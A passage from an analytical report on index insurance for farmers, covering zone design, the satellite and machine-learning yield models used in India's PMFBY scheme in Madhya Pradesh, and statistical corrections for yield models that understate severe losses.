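The satellite estimates also contain errors, which could push the result the other way. Random errors on single fields make neighbouring farms look more different than they are. Stigler and Lobell compared the estimates with 14,000 crop cuts, using ward averages, and found an average correlation over time of 0.5. When the comparison was repeated at three scales, the satellite data put the limit too low at two and too high at the third, by about 0.1 at most.

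Within wards, the average yield explained 51% of the variation, almost as much as the best possible index. Simple measures of rainfall, temperature, soil moisture and greenness explained only 10–12%. These weather figures are suspiciously low, because over four years even random numbers would explain about a third of a field's variation on average. They are therefore weak evidence about how a carefully designed weather contract would perform over decades. If they are accurate, a model could improve greatly on a weather index before reaching the limit for the ward.

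Very small zones bring back moral hazard, because a few farmers can collect a payout by neglecting their crops together or agreeing to under-report their harvests. Shenoy and Korb therefore asked, in *The Market Potential for Area–Yield Crop Insurance*, how large a zone can be before insurance based on average yields loses its advantage over rainfall insurance.

They used maize harvests from Ghana's 138 districts for 2006–2011. For each district, they estimated the yield expected from its soil, terrain and climate, and treated the difference from the actual yield as the insurable shock. They then fitted a model in which shocks in nearby 9 km squares are similar and the similarity fades with distance, disappearing beyond about 27 km. They used the model to calculate how closely a square's yield would follow the average of a zone of any size.

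The maximum zone was about 34 km by 34 km, which produced 8,000 tonnes of maize and contained roughly 5,000 maize-growing households. If the insurer centred a separate zone on each square, the limit rose to 40 km by 40 km and about 7,000 households. Shenoy and Korb conclude that area-yield insurance is viable, because thousands of farmers would struggle to manipulate an average together. In zones of 80 km by 80 km, the average carried almost no information about any one square.

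The figure of 5,000 depends on the benchmark for rainfall insurance. Shenoy and Korb cite a correlation of about 0.33 between rainfall and output, and infer that rainfall insurance leaves 67% of the variation uninsured. But the share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.33 would leave 89% uninsured. With that benchmark, their model would allow zones of about 75 km by 75 km, with more than 20,000 households. The original limit is right only if 0.33 is already the share explained.

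The model simplifies by treating each 9 km square as a single farm, so it leaves out differences between neighbouring fields. Including them could require smaller zones. The model also removes changes in yield that affect the whole country, so its results are of little use for judging protection against a nationwide drought.

The most recent field evidence comes from a 2025 study of maize in western Kenya by Kirchner and colleagues, summarised in NASA Harvest's *Where to Draw the Line*. The researchers used more than 13,000 crop cuts collected over five years to simulate insurance based on average yields. They grouped places with similar rainfall, temperature, vegetation or soil into new zones and compared these with administrative zones. *Get in the Zone* (Benami, Carter and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found that the new zones were only slightly better than the same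 number of administrative zones.

Making the zones smaller did not always help. Each zone needs enough crop cuts to produce a reliable average, so more zones mean either higher premiums or fewer cuts in each. With a fixed budget, dividing a zone reduces individual deviation but adds design error, because the average becomes noisier. A good satellite model could ease this problem by estimating yields in many small zones without a visit to each. Better measurement can therefore reduce individual deviation, but only if the insurer also redraws the zones.

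*Breaking Boundaries* reports a much larger gain for the livestock insurance in Marsabit, where new zones can triple the insurance's economic value to households. The method uses machine learning to group places that tend to have their worst seasons at the same time, which matters more for insurance than whether their ordinary seasons are similar. According to UC Davis' *Innovations in Index Insurance*, the algorithm drew 14 zones using 14 seasons of livestock outcomes predicted from satellite images of vegetation. Such predictions can show which places lose pasture in the same seasons, but not why one family loses most of its herd while a neighbour on the same pasture does not.

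The value of an area index also varies greatly from place to place. Among the 16 sublocations in the Marsabit survey, shared losses made up more than 40% of the total variation in four and less than 15% in five. An insurer that knew this could concentrate on the four where neighbours tend to have losses at the same time. In the five with less than 15%, even a perfect local index would leave families exposed to more than 85% of the variation in their losses.

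## Choosing the loss records and the benchmark yield: crop insurance in Madhya Pradesh

The researchers in northern Kenya could count missed losses because they had collected their own loss data. Developers of payout models usually have to train them on existing records, and the people who kept those records sometimes had reasons to falsify them. In the central Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, models trained on official crop yields now decide soybean claims. The same yields set the benchmark below which the insurance pays. Claims have fallen sharply and some farmers want the state to drop the models, but officials and insurers blame the old records.

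### How the national scheme calculates a claim

India's national crop insurance scheme, the Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana (PMFBY), started in 2016 and covered more than 40 million farmers in 2024–25. According to the Press Information Bureau, farmers pay at most 2% of the sum insured for monsoon grain and oilseeds, 1.5% for winter grain and oilseeds, and 5% for commercial crops. Central and state governments pay the rest of the premium.

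For widespread losses, PMFBY is index insurance, and the index is the average yield of an insurance unit, usually the area of one village council. The Ministry of Agriculture & Farmers Welfare's *Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana (PMFBY) Operational Guidelines 2023* (2023) treat every insured farmer who grows the crop in that unit as having the same percentage shortfall. For hail, flooding of single farms and a few other events, an assessor looks at the individual farm instead.

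The payment per hectare is:

(TY − AY) / TY × sum insured

AY is the unit's estimated yield this season, and TY is the threshold yield. To find TY, the insurer averages the unit's yields from the best five of the past seven years and multiplies that average by an indemnity level that the state chooses, such as 70%, 80% or 90%. If AY is at or above TY, nobody in the unit receives a payout. The payment function is the same as in a simple drought contract, except that yield replaces rainfall. TY is the trigger, and the exit point is zero.

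Until recently, AY came only from crop-cutting experiments. The usual practice is 8 to 24 cuts per crop in each unit, according to Mahaur and Khurana's (2026) report for the Centre for Science and Environment (CSE), *Implementation of Yield Estimation System based on Technology (YES-TECH) in Madhya Pradesh*. These cuts add up to more than a million a year across India. The work is slow, and local officials who know the farmers do much of it.

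### Two histories of the same harvest

Mahaur and Khurana use two invented yield histories to show how much a claim depends on past records. In both, farmers harvest 750 kg per hectare in 2025, the sum insured is Rs 42,000 per hectare and the indemnity level is 90%.

| | Recorded yields, 2019–2024 (kg/ha) | Threshold yield | Payment per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Higher records** | 1,050; 1,100; 800; 1,000; 1,150; 1,250 | 999.0 | Rs 10,468 |
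| **Lower records** | 750; 850; 810; 825; 850; 900 | 762.3 | Rs 677 |

The threshold is 24% lower in the second history, but the payment is 94% lower. The payment depends on the gap between two yields, so a moderate error in either of them can reduce it to zero or multiply it. If the lower records are accurate, Rs 677 is the right payment, because yields in this area are rarely much more than 750 kg. If officials wrote down 850 kg when the fields had produced 1,100, the farmers are losing most of what the policy should pay them.

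Mahaur and Khurana count 2025 as one of the seven years, but the ministry's example uses the seven years before the insured season. This difference changes the result only if the 2018 yield was above 1,000 kg in the first history or above 810 kg in the second.

The formula drops the two years with the lowest yields, which gives some protection against false records. If officials exaggerate the damage only in those years, the threshold doesn't change. It falls only if they also understate ordinary or good harvests.

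### The five types of model

In 2023, the national government introduced the Yield Estimation System based on Technology, or YES-TECH, to reduce the scheme's reliance on crop cuts. The system allows five types of model, and each state announces its choice at the start of the season. Mahaur and Khurana list the choices as follows.

| Model type | How it estimates the harvest | States |
|---|---|---|
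| **Semi-physical** | Calculates plant growth from sunlight, then converts it to grain | Andhra Pradesh, Haryana, Tamil Nadu (monsoon), Madhya Pradesh (winter) |
| **Machine learning** | Learns how past yields varied with satellite and weather data | Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh (monsoon) |
| **Crop simulation** | Simulates daily growth from weather, soil and farming practice | Maharashtra, Karnataka, Tamil Nadu (winter) |
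| **Crop health factor** | Combines satellite and weather measures into a score and compares it with past scores | Odisha, West Bengal (in its own scheme) |
| **Ensemble** | Combines two or more of the other types | Assam |

By Mahaur and Khurana's count, five of the states give the models the minimum weight of 30% and three give them 40%. Crop cuts make up the rest. They list Haryana among the three, but *GeoSpatial Technology for Crop yield Estimation (YES-TECH)* (2026), from the state's space applications centre (HSAC), gives its weight as 30%. Madhya Pradesh had been running its own satellite project since 2022 and went straight to a model weight of 100%.

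Suppose crop cuts correctly measure the yield at 750 kg, the threshold is 999 kg and the model's estimate is 20% too high, at 900 kg. If the model's estimate has a weight of 30%, the blended yield is 795 kg and the payment is about Rs 8,600 instead of Rs 10,468. If it has a weight of 100%, the payment is about Rs 4,200.

### From sunlight to grain

Dubey, Choudhary, Shirsath and colleagues (2023), in *Training Workshop to PMFBY Stake holders*, explain the semi-physical and machine-learning methods in slides for state officials and insurers. A semi-physical model calculates the crop's growth as:

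growth = PAR × fAPAR × ε × W × T

PAR is the sunlight that plants can use, about half of all solar radiation. fAPAR is the fraction of PAR that the crop absorbs, which can be estimated from satellite data. The efficiency ε is the weight of dry plant matter the crop makes from each unit of absorbed light. W and T reduce the estimated growth when the crop is short of water or the temperature is wrong. W equals (1 + LSWI) / (1 + the highest LSWI), where LSWI is a satellite measure of wetness.

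Adding up this growth over the season gives the crop's total dry weight, or biomass. The last step is:

yield = biomass × harvest index

The harvest index is the share of the biomass that is grain. For example, a wheat field might receive 8 megajoules of usable light per square metre in a day and absorb 70% of it. If ε is 2 grams per megajoule, W is 0.9 and T is 0.95, the crop gains about 9.6 grams of biomass per square metre that day. After 105 such days, the biomass is about 10,000 kg per hectare, and a harvest index of 0.4 gives a yield of about 4,000 kg per hectare. These inputs are illustrative, but both results are in the middle of the ranges that HSAC gives for wheat in Haryana.

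This method is only partly independent of crop-cutting data, although Dubey and colleagues list independence from such data as an advantage. Its harvest index comes from crop cuts in each district, but the organisation running the model makes those cuts itself, so false entries in old yield records do not affect the result.

### From old records to a prediction

The machine-learning method does depend on the old records. *YES-TECH for crop loss estimation*, a set of slides on the Madhya Pradesh system, describes the steps for soybean:

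1. Field staff note which crop is growing at marked points, and a classifier uses their notes and satellite images to map the soybean fields.
2. For each halka, the group of villages under one land-records official, developers compile fortnightly measures of greenness, wetness and radar reflection, plus rainfall and the number of rainy days. Radar matters most because clouds hide the fields during the monsoon.
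3. They match these measures to crop-cut yields from the previous five years and divide the state into 13 clusters of districts with similar conditions and past yields.
4. They train a neural network and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the yields from the measures.
5. They run the trained models on the current season's data. After the state's technical committee has reviewed the results with the insurers, the estimate becomes AY.

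Dubey and colleagues recommend keeping at least 30% of the records out of training and using them to check the predictions. This can expose a model that has merely memorised its training data. But the records used for checking come from the same crop cuts, so the check can't expose false yields, and a model that accurately reproduces an official's false entries gets a good score.

Madhya Pradesh had 130,989 marked points by August 2025, but these don't solve the problem either. Staff record details such as crop height, foliage and soil moisture, but they do not weigh the harvest. District officials told Mahaur and Khurana that the visits are sometimes a formality to meet targets.

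The models are least accurate for soybean, the crop where accuracy matters most. The Madhya Pradesh slides compare modelled yields with yields measured by crop cuts for the 2024 monsoon crops and the 2023–24 winter crops.

| Crop | Units where the two estimates are within 20% | Within 30% |
|---|---|---|
| **Soybean** | 30% | 44% |
| **Irrigated paddy** | 47% | 70% |
| **Gram (chickpea)** | 65% | 80% |
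| **Irrigated wheat** | 67% | 82% |

Soybean accounted for 78% of the claims paid on the state's six main insured crops between 2016 and 2024–25. Errors in the crop cuts cause some of the disagreement, so these figures do not measure the model's error alone. But the insurers' own remote-sensing teams told Mahaur and Khurana that the estimates could be off by 20–30%. In the example with a threshold of 999 kg, an overestimate of 30% would reduce the payment from Rs 10,468 to about Rs 1,000.

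A similar soybean model in neighbouring Maharashtra had typical errors of 240 to 430 kg per hectare, depending on the cluster, according to the workshop slides. In the same example, an overestimate of 249 kg is enough to cancel the whole payment. Vinaykumar Awate, a senior agriculture official in Maharashtra, said at a webinar in May 2026 that crop cuts and modelled yields differed enormously in some of the state's districts. He called for independent analysis, according to Down To Earth (2026), an environmental magazine.

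### What farmers and officials reported

Mahaur and Khurana interviewed about 50 farmers in 13 villages in the districts of Bhopal, Sehore and Vidisha, along with officials and insurers. They chose these districts because farmers there had demanded an end to the new system, so the interviews can't show how common the complaints are across the state.

Large soybean growers said their payments no longer matched their losses. One farmer in Sehore had received nothing in four years, despite losing more than 60% of the soybean crop in at least two of those years. Several described fields that looked ready for harvest but had empty pods, and a government field officer in Bhopal confirmed there had been many such cases.

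The method can miss empty pods because a soybean plant with no beans can still have normal leaves and stems. A semi-physical model that applied the usual harvest index would calculate a normal yield. A machine-learning model has the same problem unless it has data on something that tends to accompany empty pods, such as heavy rain at a particular stage of growth. State officials blame farming practices and seed varieties, which may explain the empty pods, but a crop cut would still have found very little grain. If empty pods were common across an insurance unit, the model missed a loss that the old crop-cutting method would have caught.

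Other complaints have less to do with satellites. Farmers asked how a satellite could detect damage by a herd of deer, but PMFBY's cover for attacks by wild animals is optional. Down To Earth (2026) also describes a farmer in Sehore who lost over a third of his soybean to rain and animals in 2025 and was still waiting for payment a year later. Even with a perfect yield estimate, he would receive nothing for a general shortfall if the rest of his unit had a normal harvest. This kind of individual deviation also occurred when PMFBY used crop cutting.

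District officials described two farmers with adjacent fields of the same size who received Rs 40,000 and Rs 60,000 for similar losses. The area formula can't produce that difference if both farmers insured the same crop in the same unit for the same sum. A unit boundary may run between the fields, or one farmer may have had a separate claim for local damage. Mahaur and Khurana do not say which. If a boundary was the cause, the neighbours would receive different payments even with an accurate model.

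Some wheat and paddy growers were satisfied, mainly because the money came sooner. Officials said claims used to take several years. But IANS's *MP CM transfers Rs 1,460 crore crop insurance to farmers* (2026) reports that the state's farmers received payments for the 2025 monsoon season only on 19 July 2026, about nine months after the season ended.

Small farmers said they had never received adequate payments under crop cutting, and that large landowners got generous ones through friendships with local officials. District officials and insurers also said that staff had understated yields to increase claims. The allegation is more credible because these groups have different interests, but insurers gain when claims fall, and officials may prefer to blame the farmers who are protesting.

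The payment formula also makes the small farmers' account harder to interpret, because understating a unit's yield raises the payment for every insured soybean grower there, including the small ones. Powerful landowners could still have won better treatment for their own villages, and they would have collected more because they insured more land. Favouring some farmers over others in the same unit would be easier in claims for local damage, which assessors judge farm by farm.

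### The fall in claims

Between 2018 and 2024, monsoon claims in the three districts fell from Rs 2.18 billion to Rs 552 million, and winter claims from Rs 1.1 billion to Rs 93 million, according to Down To Earth. This comparison can be misleading because either year could have had unusual weather. The Madhya Pradesh slides give yearly statewide figures for soybean and paddy, but without a unit. The table assumes they are in hundreds of rupees, which would fit the total claims, and converts them to rupees.

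| Claims per insured hectare (Rs) | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Soybean** | 3,633 | 11,553 | 3,483 | 12,278 | 11,280 | 2,436 | 1,394 | 1,277 | 2,527 |
| **Paddy** | 148 | 2,390 | 1,672 | 373 | 4,100 | 1,368 | 2,734 | 2,725 | 2,336 |

Soybean claims fell by 78% in 2021, a year before the state began using satellite estimates, so the models can't have caused that drop. They may have helped keep claims low afterwards, since claims in 2022 and 2023 were lower than in any earlier year in the table. Average paddy claims, by contrast, were about 55% higher in the three years with satellite estimates than in the six years before.

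State officials say there were fewer losses after 2022, but farmers disagree. In three of the six years before satellite estimates began, soybean claims were above Rs 11,000 per hectare. If bad years came at random half the time, there would be a one in eight chance of three seasons in a row without one, so luck could explain part of the pattern.

The state has continued to pay claims. For the 2025 monsoon season, IANS reports payments of Rs 14.6 billion to 1.05 million farmers, an average of nearly Rs 14,000 each. Based on PIB's enrolment figure, about 39% of insured farmers received a payment.

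In November 2025, the national agriculture minister, Shivraj Singh Chouhan, ordered an inquiry after farmers in Madhya Pradesh and Maharashtra complained of receiving Re 1, Rs 3 or Rs 5. KNN India's *Agriculture Minister Orders Probe Into Nominal PMFBY Payouts After Farmer Complaints* (2025) reports that officials said the initial payments were small because individual farmers had filed multiple applications, and that they later adjusted the amounts. Chouhan rejected this explanation and ordered field checks and a review of how accurate the satellite assessments were, though ordering a review does not establish that the assessments were wrong.

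The formula can produce very small payments however yields are measured. If the threshold is 762.3 kg and the estimate is 762 kg, a farmer with a tenth of a hectare receives less than Rs 2. The 2023 guidelines allow states to withhold very small claims and put the money into a technology fund, which also helps pay for YES-TECH. Withholding these claims would prevent embarrassing payments but would not make the yield estimates more accurate.

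### Can low records explain low payments?

Mahaur and Khurana conclude that claims were low mainly because years of understated yields had lowered the threshold. The insurers and the state science council that runs the models agree. But state officials also say the models were trained on those same records. A model trained on understated yields should understate the current harvest too, which would push the payment back up.

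The table shows how these errors interact. The unit's true yield averaged 1,110 kg over its best five years, this season's harvest is 750 kg, and the indemnity level is 90%. Records marked "low" understate every yield by 24%, which gives the same threshold as the lower history above.

| Threshold based on | Estimate of this harvest | Payment per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate records** | 750 kg (accurate) | Rs 10,468 |
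| **Low records** | 750 kg (accurate) | Rs 677 |
| **Low records** | 572 kg (24% too low) | Rs 10,468 |
| **Low records** | 661 kg (12% too low) | Rs 5,573 |
| **Accurate records** | 661 kg (12% too low) | Rs 14,204 |
| **Accurate records** | 572 kg (24% too low) | Rs 17,939 |

If the threshold and the current yield estimate are too low by the same proportion, the errors cancel and the farmer receives the correct amount. Low records therefore reduce payments only if the current estimate is less biased than the threshold.

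This can happen with a semi-physical model, which does not learn from old yields. Madhya Pradesh uses one in its winter wheat estimates, so the explanation is plausible for wheat. The state uses only machine learning for soybean, so there the explanation needs an extra assumption about how officials falsified the records.

They may have done so in some places but not others. Suppose yields were understated by 24% in half the units in a cluster and recorded accurately in the other half. A model trained on all of them might predict yields about 12% too low everywhere. In the units with false records, the threshold would be too low by more than the estimate, and farmers would receive Rs 5,573, about half of what they should. Farmers in the units with accurate records would receive Rs 14,204, which is too much. If this happened, payments should have risen in places with accurate records. Mahaur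 and Khurana report that paddy farmers in Jabalpur district received their first payments in years under the new system, but that could have other causes.

The effect of the falsification also depends on its timing. If officials exaggerated losses mainly in bad seasons, the model would learn to link bad weather with extremely low yields. The threshold would change little, because the formula drops the two lowest years. The insurance would then overpay in the next bad season, which is the opposite of what the soybean farmers report.

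The model could also overestimate poor harvests even if every record were accurate. Fitted models tend to predict extreme values as less extreme than they are (compression toward the mean), which would reduce payments for severe losses.

The 2024 comparison with crop cuts suggests that no single explanation fits all three districts. In the soybean cluster containing Vidisha and Bhopal, only 7% of units had a modelled yield within 20% of the crop cuts. The deviation was below −20% in 73% of units and above +20% in 20%. In the cluster containing Sehore, the deviation was below −20% in 22% of units and above +20% in 58%.

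The soybean figures do not show which estimate was higher, but the direction clearly differs between the two clusters. The model's yields were mostly higher than the crop cuts in one cluster, which lowers claims, and mostly lower in the other, where a return to crop cutting would probably have reduced payments. If the signs mean the same as in the wheat table, the cluster with the higher model yields is Vidisha and Bhopal. Crop cuts no longer decided soybean claims in 2024, so staff had less reason to understate them, and model error is a serious possibility in that cluster.

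The state could test whether low official thresholds caused the fall in claims, using estimates it already has to produce. Dubey and colleagues say that states must run their chosen model for past years, back to 2017, to check that it is consistent. They add that the results are "not meant for changing AY and TY values", but analysts could still use them to calculate a second set of thresholds and see what each farmer would have received. If payments rose substantially, low official thresholds would be a likely cause. If they hardly changed, good seasons or errors in the model would be more likely.

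Using the same model for the threshold and the current harvest would also cancel any constant percentage error. The crop health factor already does this by comparing each season's score with past scores from the same method, but it can still miss losses. In a comparison for paddy across 2,706 village councils, it gave the same level of loss as crop cuts in 54% of councils. Crop cuts indicated a much larger loss than the crop health factor in 19% and a much smaller loss in 8%.

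### Training later models on earlier estimates

State officials expect claims to become more accurate as later models learn from yields that earlier models estimated. But those estimates contain no new information about the harvest. If the first model estimates 76 kg for every 100 kg harvested, a second model trained on its estimates will learn to do the same. The second model's measured error would fall almost to zero, because developers would be comparing its estimates with the first model's instead of with weighed grain.

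The officials are partly right about payments, because modelled yields are also replacing the old records used to set the threshold. Satellite estimates began to decide claims in 2022, so by the 2029 monsoon season all seven years of yields used for the threshold could come from models. If those models all understate yields by the same proportion, the error will cancel out and payments can still be correct.

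This does not help with errors that change from season to season. If a model estimates 1,000 kg in a year of empty pods when the fields produced 400 kg, that year enters the new training data as an ordinary harvest. Later models learn that a green crop with empty pods yields 1,000 kg. The old crop cuts were flawed, but they included some cases in which a healthy-looking field produced little grain.

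Mahaur and Khurana, like the insurers, suggest temporarily replacing the threshold with an "ideal yield" that better reflects what the land can produce. This would work if the model's estimates were accurate and only the threshold were too low. If the model has inherited the same bias, farmers in the example would receive Rs 17,939 instead of Rs 10,468, and governments would bear most of the cost through the premium subsidy. An ideal yield could also compensate farmers every year for a permanent decline in productivity, which farmers and insurers' field officers report for some local seed varieties.

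Fresh crop cuts would help show which side of the formula is wrong, provided that farmers and local officials cannot influence them. The guidelines already include a method for choosing plots with satellite data and keeping their locations secret until a few days before harvest. A phone app records the results, and insurers can watch the harvest. Madhya Pradesh makes 300 to 400 special crop cuts in its major growing districts. Even a modest number of reliable measurements could show whether the model's estimates are too high or too low, and developers could train the next version on weighed harvests instead of the previous model's output.

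## Training the loss estimate so that severe losses are not understated

Even a model trained on accurate crop cuts could underpay the farmers with the worst harvests. Developers usually fit a prediction model by minimising its squared error, which tends to make it overestimate poor harvests and underestimate good ones (compression toward the mean). Underestimating a good harvest rarely affects anybody's payment, but overestimating a poor one reduces what the farmer receives.

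### Why squared error compresses estimates

Suppose 100 village units have identical satellite readings and weather records, but their yields range from 500 to 1,000 kg per hectare and average 750 kg. Because the model's inputs are the same for every unit, it has to give them all the same estimate. The estimate with the smallest total squared error is the average, 750 kg.

That estimate is right on average for the 100 units. Units that the model estimated at 750 kg will have true yields averaging 750 kg, so the model looks unbiased. But a farmer with a ruined crop cares about the estimates for units that really harvested 500 kg. Those estimates will average well above 500 kg, because many of those units had readings that also occur with better harvests.

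In the linear case, the size of the effect follows from R², the share of variation explained. Write y for the true yield, ŷ for the estimate and μ for the mean yield. Least squares leaves an error, y − ŷ, that has no correlation with ŷ, since otherwise rescaling the estimates would reduce the error further. The covariance of ŷ and y therefore equals the variance of ŷ. Dividing it by the variance of y gives the slope of the line that relates the average estimate to the true yield, and this ratio is R². So:

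average estimate for true yield y = μ + R² × (y − μ)

A model that explains half of the variation reports, on average, only half of each departure from the mean.

More training data doesn't solve this. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (Ting, 2024) analyses linear regression for astronomers, who see the same pattern when they estimate the properties of stars. It shows that noise in the inputs is enough to compress predictions toward the average, however many training cases there are and however accurate their labels. With a single input, the textbook formula gives a compression of 1% when the real signal varies ten times as much as the noise, 10% when it varies about three times as much, and 50% when the two vary equally. Better satellite readings would therefore reduce the compression in crop estimates, but more crop cuts would not. Anything that affects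 yield but is missing from the inputs, such as empty soybean pods, has the same effect as noise.

### What compression does to payments

Suppose an area has a mean yield of 1,000 kg per hectare, a threshold of 900 kg and a sum insured of Rs 42,000, and a model with an R² of 0.5 estimates yields there. This example leaves out scatter for now, so every unit gets exactly the average estimate for its true yield.

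| True yield (kg/ha) | Estimate (kg/ha) | Payment due (Rs) | Payment made (Rs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **800** | 900 | 4,667 | 0 |
| **500** | 750 | 18,667 | 7,000 |
| **0** | 500 | 42,000 | 18,667 |

Payments begin only when the true yield falls below 800 kg, although the contract promises them below 900 kg. With an R² of 0.8, the farmer who harvested 500 kg would receive Rs 14,000, which is much better but still a quarter less than the amount owed.

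Calculating the threshold from the same model's past estimates would correct a constant percentage error but not compression, because the threshold is based on an average over several years and compression barely changes averages.

In practice, estimates scatter around these values, so some farmers with yields of 800 kg would be paid, and so would some with 1,000 kg. If yields and estimates follow bell curves and yields have a standard deviation of 200 kg, payouts based on accurate measurement would average about Rs 1,850 a season, and payouts based on the model would average about Rs 930. An insurer that set the premium from the model's past estimates would also halve the premium, so the pricing multiple would look normal.

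### Corrections after training

Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, measured compression in neural networks that map wealth across Africa. They trained the networks on satellite images and household surveys from about 69,000 places in 30 countries to predict a wealth index from 0 to 100. The networks explained 74–76% of the variation in places not used in training, far more than most crop models do. But the average estimate rose by only 0.79 points for each point of true wealth, so poor places looked richer than they were.

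They tested two ways of stretching the estimates back out. The linear correction uses labelled cases kept out of training to fit a line, ŷ = ky + m, and then reverses it:

corrected estimate = (ŷ − m) / k

In the crop example, k is 0.5 and m is 500, so an estimate of 750 kg becomes 500 kg and an estimate of 900 kg becomes 800 kg.

The other method adapts a statistical result known as Tweedie's formula, and moves each estimate away from the values where estimates are most crowded:

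corrected estimate = ŷ − s² × (slope of log p at ŷ)

Here s² is the variance of the model's errors and p is the density of its estimates. The correction lowers estimates below the most common value, where the density is rising, and raises estimates above it. The two methods agree when the estimates follow a bell curve, but Tweedie's can also handle a distribution with several peaks.

Both corrections worked well for averages. In a simulation of aid programmes with known effects, uncorrected estimates recovered about 54% of the true effect, while both corrections recovered roughly 100%. Pettersson and colleagues also used the real survey data to compare average wealth across county-sized regions. Tweedie's correction raised the slope from 0.83 to 0.90, and to 0.99 in regions with at least 100 surveyed places.

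Stretching the estimates also enlarges their random errors, which affects payments to individual farmers. In the crop example, the typical error rises from 141 kg to 200 kg. The next table includes these errors and shows average payments in rupees, rounded to the nearest hundred.

| True yield (kg/ha) | Payment due | Original estimates | Stretched estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **500** | 18,700 | 7,100 | 18,700 |
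| **800** | 4,700 | 1,900 | 6,500 |
| **1,000** | 0 | 400 | 1,800 |
| **All seasons** | 1,800 | 900 | 3,300 |

Farmers with ruined crops now receive the right amount on average, though some get far more and others far less. Many farmers with normal harvests are also paid, and the scheme costs about 1.8 times what it would if losses were measured accurately. Pettersson and colleagues warn that corrected estimates may predict individual cases less accurately.

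A stretched estimate is therefore suitable for estimating a state's total losses or comparing districts. It could also suit an insurance unit whose yield is the average of many separately estimated fields, provided that the errors on those fields are unrelated. But if a whole unit has empty pods, every estimate in it is too high and averaging doesn't help. The correction also has to be calibrated against accurate yields. Using Indian crop-cut records that officials had falsified would stretch the estimates toward false values.

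Two other methods have similar trade-offs. Ratledge and colleagues (2022) proposed one of them, a training penalty that depends on the average error within each fifth of the wealth distribution and targets the worst fifth. In the African data, the penalty reduced bias at the extremes of the distribution, raising the slope to 0.99, but it also made the model less accurate overall, lowering R² to 0.67–0.70.

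Prediction-powered inference instead uses fresh measurements. If new crop cuts show that the estimates in a district are 100 kg too high on average, the analyst subtracts 100 kg from the district's average. This can remove an error specific to one season, which a correction based on old data can't do. But it corrects only the average, so units that did much worse than their neighbours still look too similar to them.

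### A more accurate model can miss more losses

Schmidt, Odening and Ritter (2021), in *Estimation of the weather-yield nexus with Artificial Neural Networks*, compared neural networks with ordinary regression on yields from German farms. After removing outliers, they had 3,344 wheat farms and 698 rapeseed farms with records for 2003–2018. The regression used monthly temperature, rainfall and soil moisture from April to June, including squares and interactions. One network used monthly weather and the other daily weather. The test years were 2016–2018.

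They counted a missed loss when a farm's yield was below its own average but the model predicted an above-average yield, and an unneeded payment in the opposite case. They expressed both counts as shares of all observations.

| Crop and model | Typical error (kg/ha) | Missed losses | Unneeded payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wheat, regression** | 1,306 | 21.3% | 31.6% |
| **Wheat, network with monthly data** | 1,444 | 19.4% | 31.6% |
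| **Wheat, network with daily data** | 1,238 | 25.6% | 22.3% |
| **Rapeseed, regression** | 902 | 27.3% | 27.0% |
| **Rapeseed, network with monthly data** | 862 | 21.1% | 26.7% |
| **Rapeseed, network with daily data** | 789 | 18.1% | 32.3% |

The daily network reduced the typical error by 5% for wheat and about 13% for rapeseed, and it missed the fewest rapeseed losses. For wheat, though, the most accurate model missed the most losses and the least accurate missed the fewest. In the 2018 drought, the regression and the daily network each missed a loss in 42% of wheat cases, compared with 26% for the monthly network.

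Part of the reason may be that the networks' predictions stayed closer to the average. Schmidt and colleagues note that they varied less than the regression's, especially with daily data. Staying close to the average helps reduce squared error when the weather explains little, but it also understates how bad the bad years are.

Squared error also rewards accuracy that has no effect on payments. If a model's estimate of a 1,300 kg harvest improves from 1,100 kg to 1,250 kg, its squared error falls, but if insurance pays only for harvests below 900 kg, the payment is zero with either estimate.

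The German results are limited as evidence about insurance because any yield below the farm's average counts as a loss, however small the shortfall. Three test years, including one severe drought, are also too few to rank the models reliably. The low overall accuracy is harder to dismiss, since the regression got the direction wrong in 53% of wheat cases, no better than chance, and the best network did so in 48%. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that weather data leave a lot of basis risk however they are modelled, and suggest including basis risk in the training objective.

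### Training on the policyholder's utility

A developer can do this by skipping the yield estimate and training a network to choose the payment. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Managing Weather Risk with a Neural Network-Based Index Insurance*, trained one to maximise the average of:

U(w − L + I(x) − P)

Here I(x) is the payment for weather x, and w, L and P are wealth, loss and premium, as in Clarke's model. U is a utility function for a fairly cautious farmer, with a relative risk aversion of about 3.1. The premium rises in step with the average payment, so the network can't improve its score just by paying everybody more. An extra dollar is worth most after a severe loss, so training gives those cases more weight than squared error would.

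They used corn yields from 84 counties in Illinois for 1925–2018, adjusted for the long-term rise in yields. They also used 72 weather measures, far more than a conventional contract uses, covering monthly rainfall and five monthly measures of temperature and humidity. In *Advancements in Weather Index Insurance*, Wijesena and Pradhan (2025) reviewed 71 studies of weather insurance design and found that cumulative rainfall was the most common index and that few studies combined several measures.

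Chen and colleagues trained on the earliest 70% of the data, used the next 15% to choose the network's size, and tested the contracts on the final 15%. The table gives the main results per acre. Without insurance, the certainty equivalent was $425.

| Contract | Gain in certainty equivalent | Reduction in the standard deviation of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear, one temperature measure** | $0.69 | 5% |
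| **Linear, five measures** | $3.91 | 10% |
| **Cubic, five measures** | $4.90 | 12% |
| **Network, five measures** | $11.94 | 20% |
| **Linear, 72 measures** | $12.61 | 25% |
| **Network, 72 measures** | $19.36 | 40% |

The premiums were all between $24 and $29, so the better results did not come from buying much more cover. The full network also raised wealth at the fifth percentile, the level farmers fall below one time in twenty, from $326 to $380. The linear contract with one measure, which resembles products now on sale, raised it only to $333.

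Adding weather data to a linear rule produced about two-thirds of the improvement over that simple contract, and the network added the rest. The contracts with five measures are a less fair comparison, because Chen and colleagues picked the five that most affected the network's payments, and a linear contract might have done better with a different five. These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of training on utility, because the developers trained all the contracts toward the same goal. The contracts differ in their inputs and the shape of their payment rules.

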